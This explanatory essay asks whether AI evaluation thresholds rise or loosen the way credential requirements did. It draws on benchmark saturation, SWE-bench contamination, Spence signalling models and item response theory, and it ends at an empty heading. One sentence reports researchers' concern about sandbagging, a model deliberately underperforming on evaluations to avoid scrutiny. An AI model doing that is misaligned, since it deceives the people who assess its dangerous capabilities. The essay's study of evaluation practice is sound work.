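# Do AI evaluation thresholds drift like credentials when many models pass them?

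## What it means for an evaluation threshold to drift

An evaluation threshold is the test result at which a decision about an AI model changes. A company may release a model only if it earns a certain safety grade, a hospital may buy one only if it reaches a minimum score, and a regulator may demand extra safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability. A threshold drifts when the performance it requires in practice changes over time. This can happen because people rewrite the threshold, or because the test or the field of competing models changes while the wording stays the same. Sociologists and economists have described a similar change in hiring, where employers came to ask for higher degrees as more applicants held the lower ones.

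Leading models now easily pass GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It includes only questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page gives human baselines of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, 105 of 138 models scored above the expert baseline and 26 scored above 90% as of the last update on September 1, 2026. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

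The test has no official pass mark, so suppose a buyer set one at 90%. The 26 models above that mark score within 5.3 percentage points of each other, a difference of about ten questions. Their prices range from $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill for text), and their response times from under nine seconds to more than twelve minutes. A pass shows that a model answers difficult science questions more accurately than the human experts did. That is useful to know, but ten questions are little basis for choosing among 26 products, and the buyer's own work may look nothing like the test. NIST, the US standards agency, addressed this problem in a February 2026 report that used results from 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. According to a summary by the lab Future Ethics, the report separates accuracy on a benchmark's own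 questions from accuracy that generalizes beyond them, and a procurement team needs to know how far a score generalizes.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and who sets the thresholds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. A benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, is a narrower kind of evaluation that uses a standardized test on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare systems. An uplift study is another kind, in which researchers compare people who have access to a model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. A threshold is a cutoff that somebody sets on an evaluation's results and ties to a consequence. A single benchmark can have several thresholds or none.

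Developers set many of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as prominent examples. In each, the company commits to stronger security and deployment controls when a model reaches stated capability levels. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite a count by the evaluation group METR, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies. They criticize the companies for setting these thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and for relying on internal tests that outsiders cannot check.

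Regulators have mostly worked with proxies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. These figures measure the size of a training run, so a regulator can apply them before anyone tests the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead start from harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Someone still has to work out which test result corresponds to that much harm. Buyers write thresholds into tenders, contracts and internal rules, usually as a minimum score or a required certificate.

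### Pass marks and capability thresholds

Thresholds differ in whether a developer benefits from reaching them. A pass mark is a threshold the developer wants its model to reach, such as a minimum score for purchase or a safety grade for release. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must spend money and time on stronger safeguards. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to get the best performance out of a model when a pass mark is at stake, and much less incentive when a high score would bring restrictions. Researchers also worry about "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability on an evaluation, possibly to avoid scrutiny or restrictions.

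A higher score on a single benchmark can be both a selling point for a model and a step toward a danger level. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark, a set of 500 real software problems, as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, in which the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that the benchmark also became a standard figure in announcements of new frontier models.

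Upward drift in a threshold can make a safety rule stricter or looser, depending on the type of threshold. If a regulator raises the safety grade that a model needs for release, the rule becomes stricter. If a developer raises the level of hacking ability at which safeguards apply, the rule becomes looser, because the developer can then release a more dangerous model without them.

It can also be hard to tell from a capability threshold's wording how high it is. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" cyber level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025 applies when a model's help with attacks would bring "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's wording as describing what the model can do and Google DeepMind's as describing what would follow, and point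 out that a model could meet the OpenAI description without triggering the Google DeepMind threshold. A company that switched from one kind of wording to the other would move its threshold without changing any numbers.

### Fixed standards, rank and inflation

A judgment is criterion-referenced when the judge compares a candidate with a fixed standard, as in a driving test, where every learner who drives safely passes, however many there are. It is norm-referenced when the judge compares the candidate with other candidates, as when a university gives scholarships to its ten best applicants. For an AI buyer, "at least 90% on GPQA Diamond" is a criterion-referenced requirement, while "among the five best models on the leaderboard" is norm-referenced.

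Norm-referenced thresholds drift without anyone editing the rule, because the score needed for a place in the top five rises whenever the leaders improve. The same mechanism can loosen a safety threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frontier developers use marginal risk analysis, which means they assess how much danger a new model adds to what existing models already pose. If each model adds only a little to the last, a long series of acceptable steps can end at a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start, and the paper warns of a "gradual normalization of intolerable risks". For its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind instead compares the model with a world without generative AI, a baseline that does not move with each release.

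The idea that some goods lose value as more people obtain them goes back to the economist Fred Hirsch, who called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His examples include leadership positions, which only a few people can hold, and land for leisure, which crowding spoils. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of the book in The Harvard Crimson, retells his best-known illustration. A man at a circus stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone else does the same, which leaves them all with sore calves and no happier. A test result is a positional signal in this sense if its value to the holder depends on how few others have it. Fitness for purpose doesn't depend on scarcity. A model that translates medical leaflets well enough for a hospital remains good enough when twenty competitors can do it too.

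Three years after Hirsch, the sociologist Randall Collins applied similar reasoning to education in *The Credential Society* (1979). He described a rising "credential price of jobs" in the United States and treated diplomas as a currency that loses value as schools issue more of it. By the 1960s nearly everyone finished high school and half of each cohort went on to college, but neither level secured the kind of job it once had. Collins imagined the trend continuing until a manual laborer needed four years of college. Credential inflation is a rise in the qualification demanded for a job without a matching rise in what the job requires. Much of the argument depends on that last condition, which Collins supported by claiming that people learn most job skills at work, so longer schooling does little to prepare them. Credential inflation becomes an upward ratchet when employers keep raising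 a requirement because too many applicants meet it, and never return to the earlier level.

Saturation describes the test itself. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell its best models apart and those models are near the highest score that seems attainable. If the models bunch together well below that score, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new generation of models may end. Human-level performance is not part of the definition of saturation, because a test can go on separating models long after they have overtaken people. The paper found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it studied.

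Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They call the result R and compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that uncertainty. On GPQA Diamond, the best and fifth-best scores in the Vals AI list are 95.45% and 93.94%, which gives an index of about 0.97, well inside the range they label "very high". The exact value depends on how the uncertainty is estimated. Their default setting deliberately gives less weight to the number of questions, and using the full 198 lowers the index to about 0.64, or "moderate". They also note that a saturated score can mean that models have solved the task, if the benchmark was a valid test of it.

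### Four reasons a threshold may move

A threshold may rise because passing no longer sets a model apart. Suppose a ministry buying translation software requires a score of 80% on a language test. If only two vendors pass, the ministry has little left to decide. If thirty pass, it may raise the requirement to 90% simply to shorten the list, even though the documents it needs translated haven't changed.

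A threshold may also move because the test has stopped measuring what people use it to measure. Psychologists would say the test has lost construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. OpenAI gave this reason in February 2026 when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. Those faulty tasks make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark, which leaves little room for legitimate gains above 80.9%. The company also found signs that models had seen problems and solutions during training, and it recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the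 benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Contamination of this kind makes a threshold drift even if nobody changes it, since a model that has seen the answers can reach the same score with less skill.

Sometimes the job has become more demanding. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, gives the example of drafting, which did not traditionally require a degree but came to involve complex architectural software. An AI model's job also becomes more demanding when a buyer that once used it to answer staff questions wants it to change records unsupervised.

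For a capability threshold, the equivalent is a change in how much harm a given ability can do. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. With 1,000 attempts, a 1% chance of success and $1 million lost per success, the expected harm is $10 million. If better defenses halve the chance of success, the expected harm falls to $5 million, and the same limit on harm would permit a more capable model. Releasing a model with open weights, which anyone can copy and modify, can increase the exposure and so justify a lower threshold.

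Finally, meeting the threshold may have become inconvenient. A developer whose model falls short of a pass mark would like a lower one, while a developer whose model is about to reach a capability threshold would like it raised, made vaguer or removed. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker conditions, its rivals also have reason to do so.

Each reason should leave different traces.

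| Reason for the move | What happens beforehand | What the new threshold looks like | What would count against this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass no longer confers rank | Many models pass, while the task stays the same and the test has no known fault | It separates the current leaders, and it rises again once they pass | The threshold stays put although nearly every model passes |
| The test stopped measuring | An audit finds faults, answers leak, or scores fail to carry over to fresh questions | It uses a repaired or new test of the same ability, and the required score may go up or down | The replacement has the same faults, or nobody can point to a fault in the old test |
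| The job became more demanding | Users give models harder or riskier work, or the harm from a given ability changes | It corresponds to the new work or harm, and buyers with unchanged work keep the old one | The requirement rises for unchanged work |
| Meeting the threshold became inconvenient | The developer's own model misses a pass mark or nears a capability threshold, or a rival goes ahead under weaker limits | The pass mark is lower, or the capability threshold is higher, vaguer or missing | The developer keeps the threshold and bears the cost |

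Timing alone will rarely show which reason was behind a change. Scores bunch together at the top of a test when passing no longer sets a model apart, but also when the remaining questions are faulty, and stalled scores often prompt someone to look for faults, as they did at OpenAI. More than one reason can also apply at once, since a developer under commercial pressure may find a real defect in an inconvenient test. Better evidence is whether the requirement changes for work that has stayed the same, and whether people repair faulty tests as readily when the repair would put them at a disadvantage.

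There are three views of why evaluation thresholds drift. The first is that passing becomes a sign of rank, so thresholds rise as more models pass. This view draws on the economist Michael Spence's model of job-market signalling. The second is that people raise thresholds or replace tests to repair a measurement that has stopped working. The third is that competition leads developers to loosen the thresholds that would require them to add safeguards.

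## The view that passing becomes a mark of rank

On this view, buyers value a pass mainly because it identifies the better developers, and they raise the threshold when it stops doing so. Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts patients' messages by urgency. It can't tell from a sales pitch which developers make good software, so it asks for a minimum score on a public test. At first only the best developers reach that score. When high scores become easier to achieve and weaker developers also pass, the hospital raises the minimum to keep them out, even though the patients' messages haven't changed. Collins described employers treating diplomas in much the same way.

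Models near the top have become harder to tell apart. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, measured this on LM Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gaps to the twentieth and fiftieth shrank by 61% and 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as coding, its next release typically gained an additional 4.8 points there. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused any of this.

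Developers have commercial reasons to care about these rankings. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats an earlier complaint that AI development is "turning into a giant leaderboard". If developers and buyers care mainly about rank, a threshold that every model passes is of little use to them.

### Spence's model of hiring

The economic theory behind this view comes from Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*. An employer can't observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see what Spence called signals, such as education, which applicants can change by spending money, time and effort. Applicants weigh that spending against the higher wage that education brings. The employer sets wages based on a belief about what education indicates, then learns after hiring how productive people are. If the results contradict the belief, the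 employer revises it and the cycle repeats. The market is in equilibrium once experience gives the employer no reason to change the belief.

Employers can use education to tell applicants apart only if it costs the less productive ones more. Otherwise everyone would face the same wages and costs and make the same choice. In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An education level of y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, and it adds nothing to what anyone produces. The employer pays 2 to workers whose education reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. That raise exceeds the cost for the less productive workers only if y* is below 1, and for the more productive ones as long as y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts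 the workers perfectly. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of worker choose different levels of education and so reveal which kind they are.

An outsider would probably assume the education requirement reflects a skill the job demands. In the example, the requirement only sorts people, and raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 costs the more productive workers more without making the sorting more accurate. Spence points out that if the two groups are equal in size, everyone would prefer no signalling. The employer would then pay everyone the average, 1.5, which is more than the more productive workers have left after paying for their education.

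### What happens when scores become cheaper

The same model can describe the hospital. Half of the developers make software worth $1 million to the hospital, and half make software worth $2 million. The hospital can't tell which is which, so it pays what it expects the software to be worth. A test score of e costs a weaker developer e/k and a stronger one e/(2k), in millions of dollars, so scores are cheaper when k is higher. Setting k = 1 gives Spence's numbers. Raising the score doesn't change how well the software sorts messages.

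The hospital pays $2 million to developers that score at least e and $1 million to the rest. A weaker developer stays below the threshold if passing would leave it no better off:

1 ≥ 2 − e/k, so e ≥ k.

A stronger developer goes for the pass if that leaves it at least as well off:

2 − e/(2k) ≥ 1, so e ≤ 2k.

Any threshold from k to 2k therefore separates the developers, and the lowest is e = k. When costs halve, k rises from 1 to 2, so the lowest threshold also doubles. The stronger developer spends k/(2k), or $500,000, to meet it, however cheap scores become. The software is worth as much to the hospital as before, and the hospital knows as much about each developer. This matches the definition of credential inflation, since the requirement has doubled for the same job.

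To show that the lowest threshold will prevail, economists must add to Spence's model a rule for how buyers interpret a score they didn't expect. Vaccari (2026) applies a standard rule called D1 in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, a study of people who use AI to demonstrate their own ability. Under D1, the buyer attributes an unexpected score to whichever kind of developer would more readily gain from producing it. Suppose that at k = 1 the hospital requires a score of 1.5. A stronger developer could stop at 1.1 and still convince the hospital, because a weaker developer would lose money on a score of 1.1 even if the hospital then paid it the full $2 million. Thresholds above k therefore fall back to k. D1 also rules out any arrangement in which both kinds of developer get the same score and a higher one is possible, since the stronger developer can raise its score slightly at lower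 cost than the weaker one.

Without such a rule, the case for drift is weaker. Any threshold from 1 to 2 separates the developers at k = 1, and any threshold from 1.5 to 3 does at k = 1.5, so a hospital that had settled on 1.8 could keep it. Costs would have to more than halve before weaker developers would meet every threshold that used to work. Thresholds can also differ for no good reason. Spence shows that employers could settle on a requirement of 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women even though the two groups are equally productive, because the results of hiring under each requirement would confirm the employers' beliefs. By the same reasoning, hospitals in two countries could demand different scores from identical software.

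The model also differs from the everyday idea of credential inflation, in which requirements rise because too many people meet them. In Spence's separating equilibrium, the proportions of stronger and weaker candidates don't affect the threshold. If the number of strong developers grew tenfold, the list of passes would be ten times as long, but the threshold would not change because every developer on the list would still be worth $2 million. Thresholds rise in this model when it becomes cheaper for weaker developers to imitate stronger ones. A long list of passes is evidence that this has happened only if it includes weak developers.

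The stronger developer's spending stays at $500,000 only because costs fall in the same proportion for everyone. Suppose instead that a new tool cuts a weaker developer's costs by a third but leaves a stronger developer's costs unchanged. Starting from k = 1, the lowest separating threshold rises to 1.5, and the stronger developer has to spend $750,000 to reach it. If the tool cuts the weaker developer's costs by half, both developers have the same costs and no score can separate them. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find a similar effect among early-career workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Purchases by less able workers raise the standard that the most able must meet, so the most able work harder than they did before AI, unless AI is very cheap. As the price of AI approaches zero, standing out is no longer worthwhile for anyone.

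### A test with a ceiling

Most tests have a maximum score, so the threshold can't rise forever. Suppose the maximum is 3. Up to k = 3 nothing changes. Beyond that, a weaker developer can get the top score for less than $1 million, and some of them will. Let p be the share of weaker developers that pass, while all the stronger ones do. The hospital pays for a pass what the average passing developer is worth:

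(2 + p)/(1 + p) = 1 + 1/(1 + p).

Weaker developers keep joining until a pass brings them no more than it costs. It raises their pay by 1/(1 + p) and costs 3/k, so

1/(1 + p) = 3/k, which gives p = k/3 − 1.

At k = 4, a third of the weaker developers pass, and they make up a quarter of all passes. At k = 6, all the weaker developers pass, and the hospital learns nothing from the result. D1 also selects this outcome, because 3 is the highest possible score, so a stronger developer can't stand out by scoring higher. The table shows how the example changes as scores become cheaper, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

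| k | Threshold | Weaker developers that pass | Payment for a pass | Stronger developer's spending | Average spending per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | none | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | none | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | one third | 1.75 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 3 | two thirds | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 3 | all | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 3 | all | 1.50 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

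Average spending is highest at k = 6, where the test has become useless for sorting. No developer can save money by being the only one to skip the test, because the hospital would assume that developer was weak. Spence also described this possibility, as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A hospital in this position could switch to a test with a higher ceiling, and the threshold would start rising again.

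A certificate with a single level behaves differently from a score that can rise in small steps. Spence notes that if education came only in lumps of one or three units, his example would have no effective signal, because one unit is too cheap to deter anyone and three units cost the productive workers more than they gain. Suppose an AI certificate requires a score of 3. At k = 1 it costs a stronger developer $1.5 million, so nobody gets one. Between k = 1.5 and k = 3 it can separate the developers perfectly, and above k = 3 it loses its value as in the table. As scores get cheaper, a certificate can therefore become informative before it becomes worthless, so a buyer who sees more developers earning one can't conclude from the number alone that it has lost value.

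### Competition for rank

A developer in Spence's model only wants to show what its software is worth, but often the reward depends on beating others. Like the ministry with thirty qualified vendors, a hospital with one contract to award may raise the required score just to shorten the list, even if every candidate's software is worth $2 million.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, developed Hirsch's idea of positional goods to explain why such competition can be wasteful. He reports that most people would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than in a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation when others have six than two weeks when others have one. When one person buys a bigger house, everyone else's looks smaller by comparison, a harm the buyer doesn't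 bear. Economists call this a positional externality. Frank argues that people therefore spend too much on housing and take too little leisure, much as rival countries spend on weapons without becoming safer. He adds that this wouldn't happen if people cared equally about their relative position in everything.

Frank's argument implies that AI developers will spend too much on qualities that buyers can easily compare, such as published scores, and too little on those they can't, such as how well a model handles a hospital's badly formatted records. This is an inference, because Frank wrote about household spending. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) reaches a related result for consumers who care about their rank. Each consumer spends an inefficiently high amount on status, and in a richer society almost everyone spends more and is worse off at any given income.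 If AI developers behaved the same way, larger budgets would mean more spending on rank, whereas in the hospital example the stronger developer never spends more than $500,000.

Two recent papers model this kind of competition among AI developers. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) extends its main model to two labs competing for a prize that goes to the higher score. Both labs spend effort, but users get only the winner's model, so the design that is best for society treats improvements as if they were worth half as much. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies developers that can raise a score by tuning a model for the benchmark. Each developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the tuning, and one developer can move up only if another moves down. Chen and colleagues prove that benchmarks as they now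 work generally have no stable outcome, because a developer just behind a rival can gain by tuning a little more, and the rival then has reason to respond. They also prove that any stable outcome would rank the models by their true capability, so competition for rank doesn't have to produce a misleading ranking.

Effort spent on ranking isn't always wasted, either. A critique of Frank published by the Cato Institute points out that a slightly more talented chief executive can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a large company, so it makes sense to look hard for small differences. The same could be true of models that find security flaws, since the best may catch a flaw that the second-best misses. Some jobs, such as trading against other firms' models, get harder as rivals improve, so raising the threshold for them wouldn't be credential inflation.

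AI models also compete on more than one ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models producers that care only about first place but compete on several leaderboards, such as one for all models and another for open-weight models. A model that cannot win the overall leaderboard can still win another. Raman and colleagues found that some developers kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses throughout the study period, and that customers spread across more developers as the leading models drew closer together. On OpenRouter, which gives access to many developers' models, the effective number of developers in use, a measure of how evenly they share the traffic, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader still handled 70% of the traffic. This would fit buyers who require a model to be near the top, then choose on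 other grounds, such as price or a particular strength, and so have little reason to raise that requirement further.

### The assumptions behind the comparison with credentials

The comparison with credentials works only for pass marks, since developers don't want to reach a capability threshold. Even some pass marks need not confer rank. A regulator that awards safety grades doesn't have a limited number of places to fill, so it can pass every model that is safe enough.

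It also matters whether a higher score makes the software better. In the hospital example it doesn't, so the rising threshold is pure waste. In practice, better training data or more computing power may raise both the score and the quality. Suppose each extra point makes the software worth $300,000 more to the hospital. At k = 4 a point costs a weaker developer $250,000, so it is worth producing even if nobody compares developers. Both kinds of developer then reach the maximum score of 3. The hospital can't use the score to tell them apart, but it gets software worth $900,000 more than before. Spence noted that education may stop working as a signal in this way if it is too productive for its cost. Cetemen and Ozdenoren find that in education, where the submitted work has no market value, no worker gains from access to AI as long as the market can still tell workers apart, but that everyone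 gains when the work is valuable and AI is cheap.

The narrowing gaps on LM Arena could mean that weaker developers have learned to produce answers people like, or that their models have become nearly as good as the leader's. The ranking would look equally crowded to a buyer in both cases, but there would be weak developers to keep out only in the first.

The view also assumes that weaker developers need more work to pass, which is perhaps its most doubtful assumption for AI. In its favor, a better model usually needs less extra work to reach a given score. But the work required also depends on access to the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of providers had far more data from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and more chances to test there privately, so a high score may come easily to a developer because it is well connected rather than because it is good. Vaccari shows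 that AI assistance can even reverse the usual pattern, so that over some range of quality, a less able applicant who uses AI may improve a letter with less work than an abler one who still writes without it. The fast catch-up that Raman and colleagues found doesn't prove that this has happened among AI developers, because a developer that is far behind may gain its next ten points easily and still need more work in total to reach the top.

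Evaluators and buyers can influence these costs. Chen and colleagues examine a procedure in which the evaluator tunes every model on the same task data before testing it. In their case study, after 3,000 steps of this tuning, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) considers certificates for companies that provide human backup when an AI system fails. A certified company promises to pay damages if its people don't catch the failure. The promise is cheaper for competent companies because they have to pay less often. If an insurer covers the damages without checking who is competent, the promise costs every company the same, and the certificate can't distinguish competent companies from the rest. A developer's promise to compensate customers for its model's mistakes should work the same way, and might be more informative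 to a buyer than another high score.

Spence's employer relies only on signals, whereas an AI buyer can often try the model first. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's model to buyers who have some direct but imperfect information. In the hospital example, once every developer passes the test, each receives $1.5 million. A stronger developer could earn $2 million by letting the hospital run the software on old messages whose urgency is already known, so it would gain from paying for any trial that costs less than $500,000. The hospital would then not need a higher threshold. Vaccari reaches a similar conclusion about job applicants, for whom a supervised work trial is harder to fake than a written application. In the separating outcome that burdens applicants least, able applicants rely on the trial first and add better written work only if the trial is too short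 to deter imitators. For AI buyers, a trial of a few weeks may still miss a rare but dangerous mistake.

Spence limited his model to markets with many signallers who appear too rarely to build a reputation, but AI developers are few and release models often. The LM Arena data that Raman and colleagues used cover 422 models from 59 organizations, or about seven each. A developer whose model disappoints after a high score will soon be asking the same customers to buy the next one, and customers who remember will rely less on the score. But frequent releases can also make it harder for customers to correct their beliefs as Spence's employers do, by watching how the people they hired turn out. By the time a hospital has learned how well one model works, the developer may have replaced it.

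### How far researchers have applied the model to AI evaluations

Researchers writing about AI have used the language of signalling more often than they have used Spence's model. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) proposed treating developers' audits, fairness scores and public commitments as signals, and asked how easily a developer could send each one without behaving as it implies. Her paper builds mainly on games about how senders and receivers come to share a language, and it doesn't derive a threshold. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses "signal" in the statistical sense, treating benchmark scores as noisy measurements of hidden quality.

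The leaderboard models come closer, because developers in them spend money to improve how they compare with rivals. But these models deal with rank or win rates, not with a buyer who sets a pass mark and later raises it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does include buyers. In its simulation, published scores influence which provider customers choose, while the provider's true capabilities determine how satisfied those customers are. Customers differ in how far they trust leaderboards over their own experience. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, so it can't show how real buyers behave.

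Vaccari, like Cetemen and Ozdenoren, derives a standard that rises as imitation becomes easier, but it applies to job applicants and workers using AI, not to developers of AI models. The hospital example applies that result to AI evaluation thresholds by analogy. None of these papers estimates how much the same pass costs a weaker developer and a stronger one, which is the number the analogy most depends on. Procurement records could provide more direct evidence if they showed that buyers raised the required score for the same work after weaker developers began to pass. Education researchers have had decades to look for the equivalent pattern in degree requirements.

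## The view that raising a threshold repairs the measurement

Harder AI tests can be defended as ordinary maintenance, needed when models exceed the range that the old tests can measure. A scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for every heavier patient, so a clinic that needs those patients' weights has to buy one with a higher limit. The new scale doesn't change what the clinic considers a healthy weight.

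Keeping a test that models have outgrown can lead evaluators to underestimate new models. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that only the hardest tasks remain as a test nears saturation, so a large gain in ability appears as a small rise in the score. Qodo, a startup that makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests missed gains on longer and more complex tasks. It then built a new test that showed those gains.

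The case is even stronger for capability thresholds. Suppose a model solves nearly every task on a hacking test, and the threshold lies above the hardest task. The developer can't tell from the score whether the model has crossed the threshold, and needs harder tasks to find out, regardless of how the model ranks against others.

### Why easy questions stop separating strong models

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, relates the chance of a correct answer to the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models. In their version, the probability of a correct answer is

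P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − θ))).

Here c is the model's ability, θ is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Psychologists usually write θ for ability, but the letters here match the economic model below. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

If two models are one unit of ability apart and a = 1, the stronger model gets 62% and the weaker one 38% on questions whose difficulty is halfway between their abilities, a difference of about 24 questions in 100. On questions four units below the weaker model's ability, they get 99.3% and 98.2%, a difference of about one question in 100.

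A question's Fisher information measures how precisely it helps estimate ability. It equals a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer and a is the question's discrimination, and it peaks at a²/4 when difficulty equals ability. With a = 1, it is 0.25 at that peak and 0.018 when ability is four units above difficulty, so about 14 questions that easy provide as much information as one well-matched question. Very hard questions are just as uninformative, because the model will almost certainly fail them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) adds that the same question can be informative at one level of ability and nearly useless at another.

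Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model that improves during training and calculated how much information each question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, gave about its ability. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very hard by the end. On three of the safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a few questions supplied most of the information about a model of median ability.

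### An economic model of benchmark decay

*The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, builds an economic model on this idea. A model's benchmark score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is its true quality, ξ is bias, ε is random noise and B is what the paper calls benchmark validity. Bias is any predictable gap between score and quality, such as the gain from leaked answers. When B falls, the noise grows. Each question adds to B in proportion to its weight and its discriminating power,

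φ(θ − c)(1 − z).

The function φ peaks when the question's difficulty, θ, equals c, the ability of the leading models. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and rises as answers leak or developers tune their models to the test.

The paper gives no numerical example, but 4P(1 − P), from item response theory with a = 1, is a suitable φ and peaks at 1. Suppose a test has 100 equally weighted questions: 60 of difficulty 0, 30 of difficulty 2 and 10 of difficulty 4. None has leaked, B is the average discriminating power, and ε is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The last column compares two leading models whose true quality differs by three points.

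| Ability of leading models (c) | B | Noise in a score (standard deviation, points) | Share of B from the 10 hardest questions | Chance that the better model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 1% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 7% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 37% | 72% |
| 6 | 0.07 | 14.5 | 61% | 56% |

By c = 6, the comparison is little better than chance. If the test maker had replaced the 60 easiest questions with questions of difficulty 4 when c reached 4, B would have risen from 0.27 to 0.83, and the better model would have come out ahead 96% of the time. Exposure would undo part of this improvement. If z were 0.5 for every question of difficulty 4, B would have risen only to 0.48, and the better model would have come out ahead 84% of the time.

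Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever faster with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write harder questions. Useful questions must roughly match the ability of the leading models, so maintaining a benchmark becomes more expensive as models improve. The paper also argues that private benchmark makers spend too little, because they pay the full cost and capture only part of the benefit. Suppose that spending I million dollars on a benchmark creates 12√I million dollars of value for everyone who uses it. Society gains most when the maker spends $36 million, but a maker that captures half of the value does best by spending $9 million. On this account, too few new tests are made, whereas the credential view implies that buyers demand harder tests than they need.

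One limit of the paper's model is that harder questions reduce the noise but not the bias. If a hospital judges message-sorting software by a medical exam, a harder exam will measure the wrong skill more precisely. Another limit is that the paper's "validity" is narrower than construct validity, because B measures only how well a test separates the leading models. A test that they all pass has a B near zero, even if the buyer only needs to know that a model passes. The paper's model therefore assumes that a test's purpose is to tell the leading models apart, which the credential view disputes.

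### The evidence on expert labor

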